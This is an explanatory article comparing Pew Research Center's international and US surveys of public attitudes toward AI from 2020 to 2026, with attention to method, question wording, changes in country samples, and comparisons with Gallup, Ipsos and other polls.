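# Pew's global surveys on AI compared with its surveys of Americans, AI experts and 20 publics in 2020

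## What Pew asked people in 25 and 37 countries about AI

The Pew Research Center is an American research organisation that polls the public on politics, religion, technology and international affairs. It takes no policy positions and is a subsidiary of the Pew Charitable Trusts, its main funder. Between October 2019 and March 2020, it asked 20 publics whether artificial intelligence (AI) had been good or bad for society. It has asked Americans every year since 2021 whether AI makes them more concerned or more excited. In 2024 it surveyed American adults and people who work on AI to compare their views. Two other reports, from October 2025 and September 2026, cover opinion on AI in many countries.

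*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) covers 25 countries, and *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Silver, Wike, Fagan and Lippert, 2026) covers 37. Moira Fagan, a Pew researcher, is the only author the two reports have in common. More than two dozen other staff worked on the 2025 report, so it makes more sense to credit the findings to Pew than to any one author.

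### How Pew collected the answers

The international results come from the Global Attitudes Survey, Pew's yearly survey of adults in many countries. Between 8 January and 26 April 2025, Pew surveyed 28,333 adults outside the United States. Interviewers telephoned people in 13 countries (Canada, Japan, South Korea and the ten European countries) and spoke to people face to face in ten others (Argentina, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Israel, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and Turkey). Australian respondents belonged to a randomly recruited panel and mostly answered online. These differences in survey mode can affect how people answer.

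For the United States, Pew used its American Trends Panel, a group of adults who have agreed to take surveys regularly. To recruit them, Pew draws a random sample of home addresses from the postal service's list, mails each household a letter with a small payment, and picks the adult with the next birthday. About 96% of the panelists who took part in 2025 answered online, and the rest answered by phone.

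The response rate for such a panel is very high or very low depending on where one starts counting. In March 2025, 89% of invited panelists took the survey. But only 11% of households had answered the recruitment survey, 73% of the people invited to join had agreed, and about a third of those were still active. Together, these rates give a cumulative response rate of about 3%. Pew weights the answers so that the sample matches the population on age, education, race, party and other characteristics. This corrects for the missing people only as far as those characteristics capture how they differ from the people who responded.

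Pew put its AI questions to two separate samples of Americans. It asked 3,605 panelists about trust in governments on 24–30 March, and 5,023 panelists about awareness and concern on 9–15 June. Pew can therefore check whether Greeks who are excited about AI also trust Greece to regulate it, but it cannot do the same for Americans, so it leaves the United States out of that part of the analysis.

Most of the headline numbers are medians across countries. Pew sorts the 25 national percentages and takes the middle one, the 13th. Each country counts once, so India weighs as much as Greece. A median of 34% means that the share of adults who hold a view is about 34% or higher in half of the countries and about 34% or lower in the other half. It does not mean that 34% of all adults in those countries, or in the world, hold that view.

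### The three questions

Before asking about awareness, interviewers told people that AI "is designed to learn tasks that humans typically do", such as "recognizing speech or pictures". They then asked whether people had "heard or read a lot, a little, or nothing at all" about it. The definition is rather old-fashioned for 2025 because it doesn't mention chatbots or anything that writes.

The next question, which may be called the concerned-or-excited question, was "Overall, how would you say the increased use of artificial intelligence in daily life ..." People could choose more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew Research Center (2026) gives the American wording, which differs only in the word "how". Pew swaps the order of the two one-sided answers for some panelists and always puts "equally" last.

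The trust question asked people how much they trusted four "countries and organizations to regulate the use of artificial intelligence effectively": the United States, China, the European Union and their own country. People could choose answers ranging from a lot of trust to none at all, or say they were not sure. The concerned-or-excited question had no such option, and 26% of people in India did not answer it.

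### Awareness follows national income

Across the countries surveyed in 2025, a median of 34% of adults had heard or read a lot about AI, 47% a little and 14% nothing. The share who had heard a lot was highest in Japan, at 53%, and lowest in Kenya, at 12%. Poushter and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between this share and a country's gross domestic product per person. A straight-line relationship with income therefore accounts for about two thirds of the variation in awareness between countries. South Korea is the obvious exception, a rich country where only 21% had heard a lot, about the same as in Brazil.

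Pew asked everybody whether they were concerned or excited about AI, including people who had just said they had heard nothing about it. In Kenya, 49% had heard nothing, but only 10% declined to say how the growing use of AI made them feel. So at least 39% of Kenyan adults gave an opinion on something they hadn't heard of before the interview, presumably based on that one-sentence definition. For this reason, national figures on concern deserve some caution in countries where fewer people have heard of AI.

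### Concern and excitement

Across the 25 countries, a median of 34% of people were more concerned than excited about AI, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were more excited than concerned. These medians add up to less than 100% because some people gave no answer and because each median can come from a different country. The share who were more concerned than excited ranged from 50% in the United States and Italy to 16% in South Korea. The table gives the 2025 results for ten of the countries.

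| Country | Heard a lot about AI | Mainly concerned | Equally both | Mainly excited | Trust own country to regulate AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 47% | 50% | 38% | 10% | 44% |
| Italy | 45% | 50% | 37% | 12% | 37% |
| Greece | 34% | 47% | 39% | 10% | 22% |
| Kenya | 12% | 31% | 43% | 17% | 54% |
| Germany | 51% | 29% | 53% | 17% | 70% |
| Japan | 53% | 28% | 55% | 16% | 41% |
| Nigeria | 17% | 24% | 36% | 20% | 46% |
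| Israel | 36% | 21% | 34% | 29% | 72% |
| India | 14% | 19% | 39% | 16% | 89% |
| South Korea | 21% | 16% | 61% | 22% | 55% |
| Median of all 25 | 34% | 34% | 42% | 16% | 55% |

Pew's summary said that people are more concerned than excited about AI. This compares only the people who lean one way or the other. Among them, the concerned outnumber the excited by about two to one at the median, and they are ahead in every country except Israel and South Korea. By Pew's count, "equally both" was the largest group in 15 of the 25 countries. By the raw percentages it was the largest in 18, but Pew presumably left out countries where the lead was within sampling error, such as Argentina, where it was 41% to 39%.

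The summary is true, but it doesn't mean that most people are more concerned than excited. No country had a clear majority who felt that way, though the share reached half in the United States and Italy. The large middle group is also hard to interpret, because somebody with strong hopes and strong fears gives the same answer as somebody who hardly cares.

### Differences within countries

The most visible differences were by age. Older adults were more concerned about AI than younger adults in 18 of the 25 countries according to Pew's text, and in 19 according to its chart. In Greece, 59% of adults aged 50 and over were mainly concerned, compared with 18% of those under 35. The gap was 28 points in Brazil but only 7 in the United States, where 54% of older adults and 47% of young adults were mainly concerned. Younger adults had also heard more about AI. In Japan, 77% of adults under 35 had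 heard a lot about it, compared with 39% of those 50 and over.

Men had heard more about AI than women in about half of the countries, with one of the larger gaps in Hungary (49% of men against 27% of women). In some countries women were more often mainly concerned, including the United Kingdom, where 47% of women and 32% of men were. People with less education were more likely to be mainly concerned in about half of the countries. Pew drew the line for "less education" after upper secondary school in high-income countries and after lower secondary school in middle-income countries.

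In several countries, older and less educated people were also less likely to answer, so the exact size of these gaps is uncertain. This difference in response seems unlikely to account for all of a gap as large as the one in Greece.

People who had heard a lot about AI tended to be more excited about it. Among South Koreans who had heard a lot, 39% were mainly excited, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. However, the most aware countries were not the most excited. Under the World Bank's income groups, the median share mainly concerned in 2025 was 36% in the 16 high-income countries and 31% in the nine middle-income ones, even though high-income countries are generally more aware. Germany and Japan are partial exceptions, with awareness above 50% but concern below the median.

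### Whom people trusted to regulate AI in 2025

A median of 55% had a lot of or some trust in their own country to regulate AI effectively, and 32% had little or none. Median trust was 53% for the European Union, 37% for the United States and 27% for China. Trust in one's own country was highest in India, at 89%, including 71% who chose "a lot", and lowest in Greece, at 22%. Among Americans, 44% trusted their country to regulate AI and 47% had little or no trust. The split was partly partisan, with 54% of Republicans and Republican leaners expressing trust, compared with 36% of Democrats and Democratic leaners.

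People's trust in governments to regulate AI probably depends partly on their views of AI, but much of it looks like general political feeling. In 19 countries, people who were mainly excited about AI trusted their own country to regulate it more than people who were mainly concerned did. In Greece the difference was 51% to 16%. But in most of the countries, supporters of the governing party were also more trusting than other people. In Germany, 43% of those with a favourable view of the right-wing populist party Alternative for Germany trusted the EU to regulate AI, against 78% of those without one. In Turkey, 57% of people with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, against 12% of those with an unfavourable view. Few respondents can have known much about AI law in the EU, the United States or China, so they may well have relied on their general opinion of each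 government.

In several countries, more people already trusted China than the United States on AI in 2025, including in Indonesia (64% to 54%), South Africa (57% to 50%) and Mexico (38% to 24%). In 19 countries, adults under 35 were more likely than those aged 50 and over to trust China on AI. In Spain, 54% of the younger group did, compared with 21% of the older group.

### The 2026 survey

The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026) reports that Pew expanded its survey to 37 countries in 2026, polling more than 50,000 people between February and June. A median of 37% were more concerned than excited about AI, and 41% were equally concerned and excited.

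The rise in the median from 34% in 2025 to 37% in 2026 doesn't show that concern grew, because the list of countries changed. The 2026 survey included Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, Singapore and Sri Lanka, none of which was in the 2025 survey. Suppose Pew had kept all 25 of the earlier countries and added 12, and nobody in the original 25 had changed their mind. The median would now be the 19th of 37 values. It would rise to 39% if people in all the new countries were more worried than the British, and fall to 29% if they were all less worried than the Germans. The three-point rise could therefore come entirely from the choice of countries.

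Following the same country from one year to the next avoids the problem. In the United States, Pew Research Center found 50% mainly concerned in June 2025 and 52% in June 2026. Each figure has a margin of error of nearly two points, so opinion could easily not have changed. In Hungary, Horváth (2026) reported in *Nálunk is nőtt az AI miatt aggódók aránya*, an article on the Hungarian news site 444, that the share of worried people had grown from 33% in 2025. Silver and colleagues write of growing awareness of AI but of growing concern only "in some places", a much more modest claim than a worldwide rise.

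They also found concern especially widespread in high-income countries, which fits the pattern in the 2025 figures. *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* (Southern, 2026) reported that people in these countries are also more likely to expect AI to eliminate jobs. In an interview with Euronews Next, cited by The News International, Fagan attributed this to people in richer countries having heard more about AI, since people who have heard more are more likely to expect job losses. That is compatible with the 2025 finding that well-informed people are more excited about AI, because a person can look forward to a technology and still expect it to put others out of work. South Koreans, the least concerned public in 2025, were among the most likely in 2026 to expect job losses.

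In 2025 young adults were less concerned about AI than older adults nearly everywhere, but Horváth reported that concern among them was rising in many places by 2026. They were more fearful than their elders about AI's effect on jobs in countries including Canada, France, India and Malaysia. These findings don't show that young adults have become more concerned about AI overall than older adults. In Greece, for example, concern among young adults could double and still be well below that of older adults.

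### Trust in China, the US and the EU in 2026

The result about China drew the most attention. CGTN's *China leads US and EU in trust to regulate AI* (2026), an article from the Chinese state broadcaster, described China as more trusted than the US and EU "among 12 countries and regions", far fewer than the 37 countries Pew surveyed. The medians in The News International cover only seven middle-income countries, where 43% trusted China, 35% the United States and 34% the EU. China came first in places including Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem.

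This ranking is sound for those seven countries in 2026, but it is much weaker as evidence of change since 2025, again because of which countries are in the median. The middle row of the next table covers only the nine middle-income countries from the 2025 survey.

| Median trust to regulate AI | China | United States | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 25 countries, 2025 | 27% | 37% | 53% |
| Nine middle-income countries, 2025 | 39% | 50% | 42% |
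| Seven middle-income countries, 2026 | 43% | 35% | 34% |

China's apparent rise from 27% to 43% shrinks to four points when the high-income countries are removed from the 2025 figure, while the United States now seems to have lost 15 points. But the middle-income countries also differ between the two years, and high figures in Nigeria (79%), India (64%) and Kenya (62%) raised the median for the United States in 2025. Removing those three lowers the 2025 median for the remaining six countries to 35%, the same as in 2026, without any change of opinion.

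The evidence is better for a real shift in how people see the U.S. and China in general. *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (Schulman, Silver and colleagues, 2026), based on a survey in three dozen countries, also found that more people had confidence in Xi Jinping than in Donald Trump. Fagan told Euronews Next that favourable views of China had risen in many middle-income countries over the past year and that this probably influenced the answers on AI. The 2025 data make that plausible. Among Turks with a favourable opinion of China, 55% trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 21% of those with an unfavourable one, so a country whose general opinion of China improves is likely to trust it more on AI as well.

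## The 2020 science survey: AI and automation as good or bad for society

*Science and Scientists Held in High Esteem Across Global Publics* (Funk, Tyson and colleagues, 2020) reported the results of Pew's International Science Survey, which covered 20 publics between October 2019 and March 2020. A median of 53% called the development of AI mostly a good thing for society, and 33% called it mostly a bad thing. These answers were much more favourable than those in 2025, when medians of 16% were mainly excited and 34% mainly concerned, but much of the difference probably comes from the questions.

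### Whom Pew asked, and what

Nine of the publics were in Europe: the UK, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden, Italy, Spain, Poland and the Czech Republic. Seven were in the Asia-Pacific region: Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia, India and Australia. The other four were Brazil, Canada, Russia and the United States. None was in Africa or the Middle East. Pew presumably wrote "publics" instead of "countries" because of Taiwan's disputed status. All 20 had sizable or growing investments in science and technology. Interviewers spoke to people face to face in Brazil, the Czech Republic, India, Poland and Russia, and by telephone everywhere else, including the United States, where Pew's more recent AI surveys use its mostly online panel.

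Pew asked respondents whether the development of AI, which it explained as "computer systems designed to imitate human behaviors", had mostly been good or bad for society. It asked the same about "using robots to automate many jobs humans have done in the past". Interviewers offered no middle answer, so anyone who thought the effects had been both good and bad, or neither, had to say so unprompted.

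The last interviews took place more than two and a half years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Pew Research Center's *People globally offer mixed views of the impact of artificial intelligence*, a short article on the same survey, lists social media algorithms, cars and household appliances as places where people encountered AI. People who approved of these uses in 2020 had not yet judged software that writes essays and computer code.

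### Where people approved of AI and where they didn't

Views differed most by region. In the Asia-Pacific region, a median of about two thirds called AI good for society and 20% called it bad, while in Europe a median of 47% called it good. The French were particularly sceptical, with 37% calling it good and 47% bad. The Dutch split almost evenly, 48% to 46%, and opinion was similarly close in the UK, Canada and the United States.

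| Public | AI has been good for society | Robots automating jobs has been good for society |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 72% | 61% |
| South Korea | 69% | 62% |
| Taiwan | 66% | 62% |
| Japan | 65% | 68% |
| Sweden | 60% | 66% |
| Spain | 60% | 37% |
| Brazil | 53% | 29% |
| United States | 47% | 41% |
| France | 37% | 35% |
| Median of all 20 | 53% | 48% |

Automation divided people more than AI did, with a median of 42% calling it bad. More people called it bad than good in the United States (50% to 41%) and Brazil (64% to 29%). Publics that viewed AI favourably didn't always view robots at work favourably. Spaniards were as positive about AI as Swedes, but 29 points less positive about automation. Many people evidently saw AI as different from machines that take jobs, a distinction that would be harder to maintain today.

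Men were more positive about AI than women in 15 of the 20 publics. In Japan, 73% of men and 56% of women called it good for society, and in the United States 53% of men and 40% of women did. The gaps on automation were at least as wide in some places. In the Netherlands, 62% of men and 41% of women approved of it, as did 52% of American men and 31% of American women.

People with more education were generally more favourable. The largest gap on AI was in the Netherlands, where 61% of people with a college education and 43% of others called it good. On automation, the gap in Italy was 65% to 38%. In 13 publics, educated people who had taken at least three science courses were more positive about automation than educated people who had taken fewer, but science training made little difference to views of AI. It seems unlikely that people disliked AI mainly because they had not studied enough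 science.

Age mattered less consistently. According to Pew Research Center, younger people were more favourable in ten publics, while in Malaysia older people were more favourable, by 57% to 49%. In 2025 the age gaps were more widespread and some were very large, as in Greece. But in 2020 Pew split each public at its median age, so people just above and just below the middle counted as "older" and "younger". In 2025 it compared adults under 35 with those aged 50 and over, and leaving out the people in between tends to produce larger gaps. So it isn't clear that the generations' views have diverged.

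### The 15 countries in both surveys

Fifteen countries took part in both the 2020 and the 2025 surveys: Australia, Brazil, Canada, India, Japan, South Korea, the United States and eight of the nine European publics (all but the Czech Republic). Singapore and Taiwan, two of the places most positive about AI, were only in the 2020 survey. Argentina, Greece, Hungary, Indonesia, Israel, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and Turkey were only in the 2025 survey. Comparing the two overall medians therefore makes little sense, even apart from any differences in the questions.

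Individual countries are a better guide. If the two questions measured roughly the same attitude, the countries with the most "good" answers in 2020 should have had the fewest worried people in 2025. For these four, that is what happened:

| Country | AI good for society, 2020 | Mainly excited, 2025 | Equally both, 2025 | Mainly concerned, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 69% | 22% | 61% | 16% |
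| India | 67% | 16% | 39% | 19% |
| Japan | 65% | 16% | 55% | 28% |
| United States | 47% | 10% | 38% | 50% |

The 2020 ranking did not hold in 2025 for Brazil or France. Brazil was at the median in 2020, with 53% calling AI good, six points above the United States. But the South African news site IT-Online reported that in 2025 Brazil was one of the five countries where about half of adults were mainly concerned about AI, along with the United States, Italy, Australia and Greece. France was one of the most sceptical publics in 2020 but was not among those five.

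A more recent poll makes it doubtful that Brazilians soured on AI while the French warmed to it. GZERO Media (2026) reported an international poll on whether AI would make society better or worse, which is much closer to what Pew asked in 2020. The balance of opinion was most negative in the United States and Canada, followed by France, the UK and Germany, and most positive in Nigeria, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil. So on the question about society, the French are still sceptical and the Brazilians still fairly hopeful. Brazilians seem both to worry about AI and to expect good from it, so the results depend on which of these a poll asks about. Germany fits this explanation too, since it was among the most negative countries in the newer poll although only 29% of Germans were mainly concerned in 2025.

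### Why the two surveys don't make a trend

In 2020, Pew asked whether AI had been good or bad for society so far. Its concerned-or-excited question asks how the growing use of AI makes people feel, and concern is mostly about the future. People can consistently think that AI has been good for society and worry about where it is going.

The lack of a middle answer in 2020 matters at least as much. In South Korea the favourable share went from 69% in 2020 to 22% in 2025, an apparent drop of 47 points. But 61% of South Koreans chose "equally both" in 2025. If about three quarters of them would have said "good" when made to pick a side, the favourable share would again be 69%, even if nobody had changed their mind. In Japan, nine tenths of the middle group would have to say "good" to match the 2020 share.

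By the same sum, almost every American who chose "equally both" would have to say "good" for the share to return to 47%. That is hard to believe, so American opinion probably did get worse, unless many of the mainly concerned people also think that AI has done good up to now. In India, even adding everyone who chose "equally both" would not bring the share back to its earlier level, but 26% there gave no answer in 2025, and their views are unknown.

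Surveys of Americans from 2026 give a rough idea of how much a middle answer changes the results. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five of them, all based on random samples. When Quinnipiac University's polling institute asked whether AI would do more good or more harm, 55% expected more harm and 34% more good. When the polling company Gallup offered "equal amounts of harm and good" in a survey with Bentley University, 52% chose it and only 9% said AI did more good, which leaves at most 39% for more harm. The surveys differ in other ways too, but on these figures the middle answer lowered the positive share by about 25 points and the negative share by about 16. If the effect is similar in other countries, a question with a middle answer will make a public look more pessimistic as well as more undecided.

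It is also fairer to compare the 47% of Americans who called AI good in 2020 with Quinnipiac's 34% than with the 10% who were mainly excited in 2025. Pew's 2020 survey and Quinnipiac's were both conducted by telephone, and neither offered a middle answer. The questions still differ, because Pew asked what AI had done and Quinnipiac asked what it will do. The 13-point fall is therefore a guess at how much opinion changed, though a much better one than the 37-point fall to the 2025 figure.

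Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) provides some evidence on when opinion moved. It draws on five yearly surveys, the latest in 32 countries. Ipsos found a sudden shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT appeared, and not much change since. Pew's two surveys fall on either side of that shift. By 2026, Ipsos found excitement and nervousness about equally common, often in the same people. People with both feelings would have had no obvious answer to Pew's 2020 question about whether AI was good or bad for society.

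### Gallup's more optimistic poll

A week after Pew published its 37-country report in September 2026, Gallup published a poll that also covered 37 countries and seemed to find the opposite. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reported more optimism than concern. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reported that positive feelings about AI were more common than negative ones in 34 of the countries. In Pew's 2025 survey, excited people outnumbered concerned people in only two of 25 countries.

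The choice of countries accounts for part of this. Pew's list leans towards rich countries, where concern is most widespread. Gallup carried out its poll with Microsoft, which sells AI products, and started with a different selection of 37 countries, which it plans to extend to 140. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that Diego-Rosell told 404 Media he had not yet seen results from larger European countries such as Germany and France.

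But the difference in countries can't fully explain the disagreement. Gallup found negative feelings ahead only in the United States, Egypt and Palestine. Positive feelings must therefore have been ahead even in the Netherlands, Canada and the UK, which Diego-Rosell said ranked near the top for worry, if those three were among Gallup's 37, as seems likely. In 2025, Pew found more people concerned than excited in all three. Nothing else suggests that the British or the Dutch became so much more positive within a year, so most of the disagreement there probably comes from the questions' wording.

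While developing its questions, Gallup tried asking people whether AI made them feel "more hopeful or more worried" about the future. Those words are more evenly matched than Pew's "excited" and "concerned", because people can be hopeful about a technology without being excited by it, and it takes little to be concerned. The people who tried out Gallup's question disliked having to choose. One woman in India said she was "70% hopeful and 30% worried". She would count as hopeful under Gallup's question, but she could answer "equally both" to Pew's.

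Gallup also limited one of its most encouraging results to people who know about AI. Chalfant reports that in 25 countries, most adults who were aware of AI expected it to improve their daily lives. Pew asks everybody, and people who have heard little about AI tend to be less excited about it. A median of 81% in Gallup's poll were aware of AI tools, so at the median about a fifth of adults would be excluded from that result.

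Pew and Gallup found similar geographic patterns. Americans are unusually negative in both polls, and Gallup also found high worry in other Western countries, which matches Pew's results for high-income countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which draws on several large surveys, found Southeast Asian countries the most optimistic and North America and Europe more sceptical. Diego-Rosell suggested that people in Egypt and Palestine, who already live with a lot of worry and stress, may carry some of it over into their feelings about AI. This could also affect Pew's figures, since its question doesn't separate worry about AI from worry in general.

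### From robots to job losses

The 2026 report by Silver, Lippert and colleagues again covered work, this time with a question about AI and the number of jobs. It found widespread pessimism about both jobs and economic inequality. The United States ranked third among the 37 countries for expecting job losses, according to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026). Pew found that 71% of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, while 5% expected more, 10% expected little difference and 14% were unsure. A majority of Americans already expected fewer jobs in 2024.

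In 2020, by contrast, 50% of Americans had called job automation bad for society. Expecting job losses is different from thinking that automation harms society, so the rise from 50% to 71% doesn't show growing pessimism either. Someone may expect robots to eliminate many jobs and welcome it, or may think that society gets richer and can support those who lose out.

The 2020 and 2026 results also differ on which countries were gloomier. In 2020 some of the most favourable answers on automation came from rich places (Japan, Sweden, South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore), and the least favourable came from Brazil, a middle-income country. In 2026 people in rich countries were gloomier about jobs. Perhaps this is because AI now threatens office work, which is more common in rich countries, while the 2020 question was about robots. But Brazilians were already worried about jobs in 2018, when 83% told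 Pew that having robots and computers do people's work would make jobs harder to find, and 80% said it would worsen inequality.

South Korea is the most puzzling case, because people there have little concern about AI but high expectations of job losses. Fagan's explanation for rich countries in general, that people there have heard more about AI, doesn't fit South Korea very well, since only 21% had heard a lot in 2025.

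Experience may be a better explanation. South Korean manufacturing had more robots per worker than any other country's when Pew wrote about the 2020 results, yet 62% of South Koreans said that automating jobs had been good for society. They may expect AI to do what robots have already done, and not see this as a disaster. Most still had concerns about AI. The 61% who chose "equally both" were as concerned as they were excited, and another 16% were mainly concerned, which adds up to more than three quarters of the population. Many of the people who expect job losses could easily be in the "equally both" group.

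## How American concern has grown since 2021, and where the US ranks

The best evidence of change over time comes from the United States, where Pew has asked its panel the concerned-or-excited question six times. The share of Americans mainly concerned about AI rose from 37% in November 2021 to 52% in June 2026, while the mainly excited share fell from 18% to 9%. The last four columns of the table show the mainly concerned share in each age group.

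| Survey | Mainly concerned | Equally both | Mainly excited | Concerned, 18–29 | Concerned, 30–49 | Concerned, 50–64 | Concerned, 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
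| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

### The jump in 2023

Fourteen points of the 15-point rise in concern came in less than eight months, between mid-December 2022 and the first week of August 2023. The "equally both" share fell ten points in that time, and the "mainly excited" share fell five. The concerned share has stayed between 50% and 52% since then.

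Pew changed the question's wording once, before the jump in concern. In 2021 it asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and began with the short definition that it later read to people in other countries. By December 2022 it had dropped both, and concern had moved by only one point. The new wording could have hidden a small change of opinion between 2021 and 2022, but it can't have caused the later jump. Survey mode can't have caused it either, because the whole panel answered online until June 2024.

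The most likely cause is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released less than three weeks before the December 2022 survey ended. Ipsos (2026) dates the sudden shift in its international surveys to the same period. But most of the worried Americans were not reacting to their own experience of ChatGPT. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of adults who had ever used it at 18% in 2023. Even if all of those users were mainly concerned, about two thirds of the mainly concerned had never tried it.

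Greater awareness of AI doesn't explain the rise in American concern very well. Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life*, a study of 11,201 adults from the summer of 2023, found that 33% of Americans had heard a lot about AI, up seven points since December 2022, and 56% had heard a little. Over the same period, concern rose from 31% to 47% among people who had heard a lot and from 39% to 58% among those who had heard a little. People who had heard a lot were less concerned in both surveys, so the growth in awareness should, if anything, have lowered overall concern slightly.

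Many people who had already heard a lot about AI must have changed their minds. The group that had heard a lot gained new members, who may have been unusually worried, but even if all of them had been mainly concerned, the share of the group that was mainly concerned would have reached only about 46%. The group's excited share also fell, from 23% to 15%.

People could worry about AI in general and still approve of particular uses. In the 2023 study, 49% thought AI did more to help than to hurt people looking for products and services online, while 15% thought the reverse. More people also thought AI helped than hurt with making cars safer and with people taking care of their health. Privacy was the big exception, with 53% saying AI mostly hurt and 10% saying it mostly helped. College graduates were more favourable than others on most uses but more negative on privacy, where 59% said AI mostly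 hurt, compared with 50% of others. On each of the eight uses, between 35% and 49% weren't sure, so many people had a general feeling about AI before they had a view of its effects.

### Opposite movements by age and party

Overall concern has stayed flat since 2023 because two large changes among age groups offset each other. Concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026 among adults under 30, and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. Adults under 30 were the least concerned group by a clear margin in 2023. By 2026, the least concerned were those aged 50 to 64, and adults under 30 were about as concerned as those over 65.

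These changes are too large to be sampling error. Pew surveyed 3,488 people in June 2026, and the margin of error for an age group that makes up a fifth of them would be about four points. New people entering the under-30 group don't alone explain its rise in concern either. About a quarter of the under-30s in 2026 had been under 18 in 2023. If the other three quarters had not changed their minds, nearly all of the newcomers would have to be mainly concerned to bring the total to 55%.

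Young adults may be worried about AI because of its effect on jobs. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* reports that the share of Americans expecting AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. The rise was largest among under-30s, from 61% to 73%, bringing them level with people aged 30 to 64. But expecting job losses doesn't always go with growing concern. Among people aged 50 to 64, the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 69% to 72%, while general concern fell by nine points. People near retirement may expect AI to eliminate jobs without expecting to lose their own.

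Young adults' pessimism extends beyond work. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) found that young adults had become more pessimistic since 2022 about whether AI would improve patients' health.

Democrats have overtaken Republicans in concern about AI. From 2021, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to be mainly concerned. By June 2025, Republican concern had fallen nine points since 2023 to 50%, close to the Democrats' 51%, according to *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026), a blog's reprint of Pew's text. A year later, Roser cited Pew figures of 56% for Democrats and 49% for Republicans.

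The change of president in January 2025 probably has something to do with this. Republicans were the more worried party under Joe Biden, and Democrats are under Donald Trump. Around the same time, Democrats lost confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI and Republicans gained some. If this explanation is right, part of what Pew measures as concern about AI is concern about who is in charge of it, and the parties could switch again under another president.

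### More use, but no more enthusiasm

Americans use AI much more than they did in 2023, but their views of it have not improved. Gottfried and colleagues surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 and found that 49% used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, and that 24% used them daily. The share using ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2023 to 44% in 2026. These increases are approximate because Pew had changed its questions by 2026. In earlier years, it asked only people who had heard of chatbots, or of ChatGPT, whether they had ever used them.

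People use chatbots mainly to look things up (42% of all adults) and for work (38% of employed adults). One in five had used them for medical advice, one in ten for emotional support and 4% for companionship. Of all adults, 30% said that chatbots helped their productivity, or about six in ten users, and 5% said that they hurt it. Fewer said that chatbots helped their creativity (21%), and more said that they hurt it (11%).

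Expectations for society were much more negative. Over the next 20 years, 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society, 16% expected a positive one, and 31% expected it to be equally good and bad. For themselves, 31% expected a negative effect and 23% a positive one. An office worker can save an hour a day with a chatbot and still think the country would be better off without AI, so it is doubtful that concern will fade as people get used to the technology.

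Young Americans are the clearest evidence against that idea. Adults under 50 were twice as likely as older ones to use ChatGPT (57% against 28%). Yet 48% of those under 30 expected AI to be bad for society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over, and they were also more pessimistic about its effect on themselves. This was a different sample from the one in June 2026, so the pessimism of the young doesn't depend on a single survey. In the 2025 international survey, by contrast, people who were online almost constantly tended to be more excited about AI than others. Ipsos found that adults under 35 were both the most nervous about AI (52% on average across 32 countries) and the most excited (56%). Young Americans now clearly show only the nervousness, since just 11% of those under 30 were mainly excited in 2026.

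Majorities also thought that AI was advancing too quickly (63%) and would make their personal information less secure (71%). Only 2% thought it was advancing too slowly. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported a similar result from an October poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, in which 64% said AI was advancing too quickly.

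### One survey, several reports

In October 2025, Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* cited a Pew study from September, in which half of Americans were mainly concerned about AI, and Pew's new global report, in which only Italy matched the American figure. Both American figures come from Pew's panel survey of June 2025, so the global report adds a comparison with other countries but no further evidence that half of Americans are mainly concerned.

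The American figures for 2026 in Pew's US series and in the 37-country report by Silver, Lippert and colleagues probably also come from the same survey. The US series has one reading for the year, from 22–28 June, and fieldwork for the 37-country report also ran until June, so it is safest to count the two as one measurement. Pew's articles on young adults, the political parties and healthcare used the June sample too. If that sample happened to be slightly more worried than Americans overall, all of these results would overstate concern.

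Other pollsters provide more useful confirmation than further Pew reports. All five surveys that Roser compared found more negative than positive views, and four of them were independent of Pew's panel. In one, an Ipsos survey for ABC News and the Washington Post, 17% of Americans called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% "extremely good". Roser also cites a Quinnipiac poll from September 2026 in which 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. He concludes that most Americans believe there is such a risk, which is a little generous, since Quinnipiac raised the possibility itself and asked only how concerned people were.

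### Whether Americans are the most worried

Axios's headline is stronger than the 2025 figures support. Only three percentage points separated the five most worried countries. Outside the United States, Pew interviewed nearly 1,200 people per country on average, which gives a margin of error of about three points or more, so any of the five could be first.

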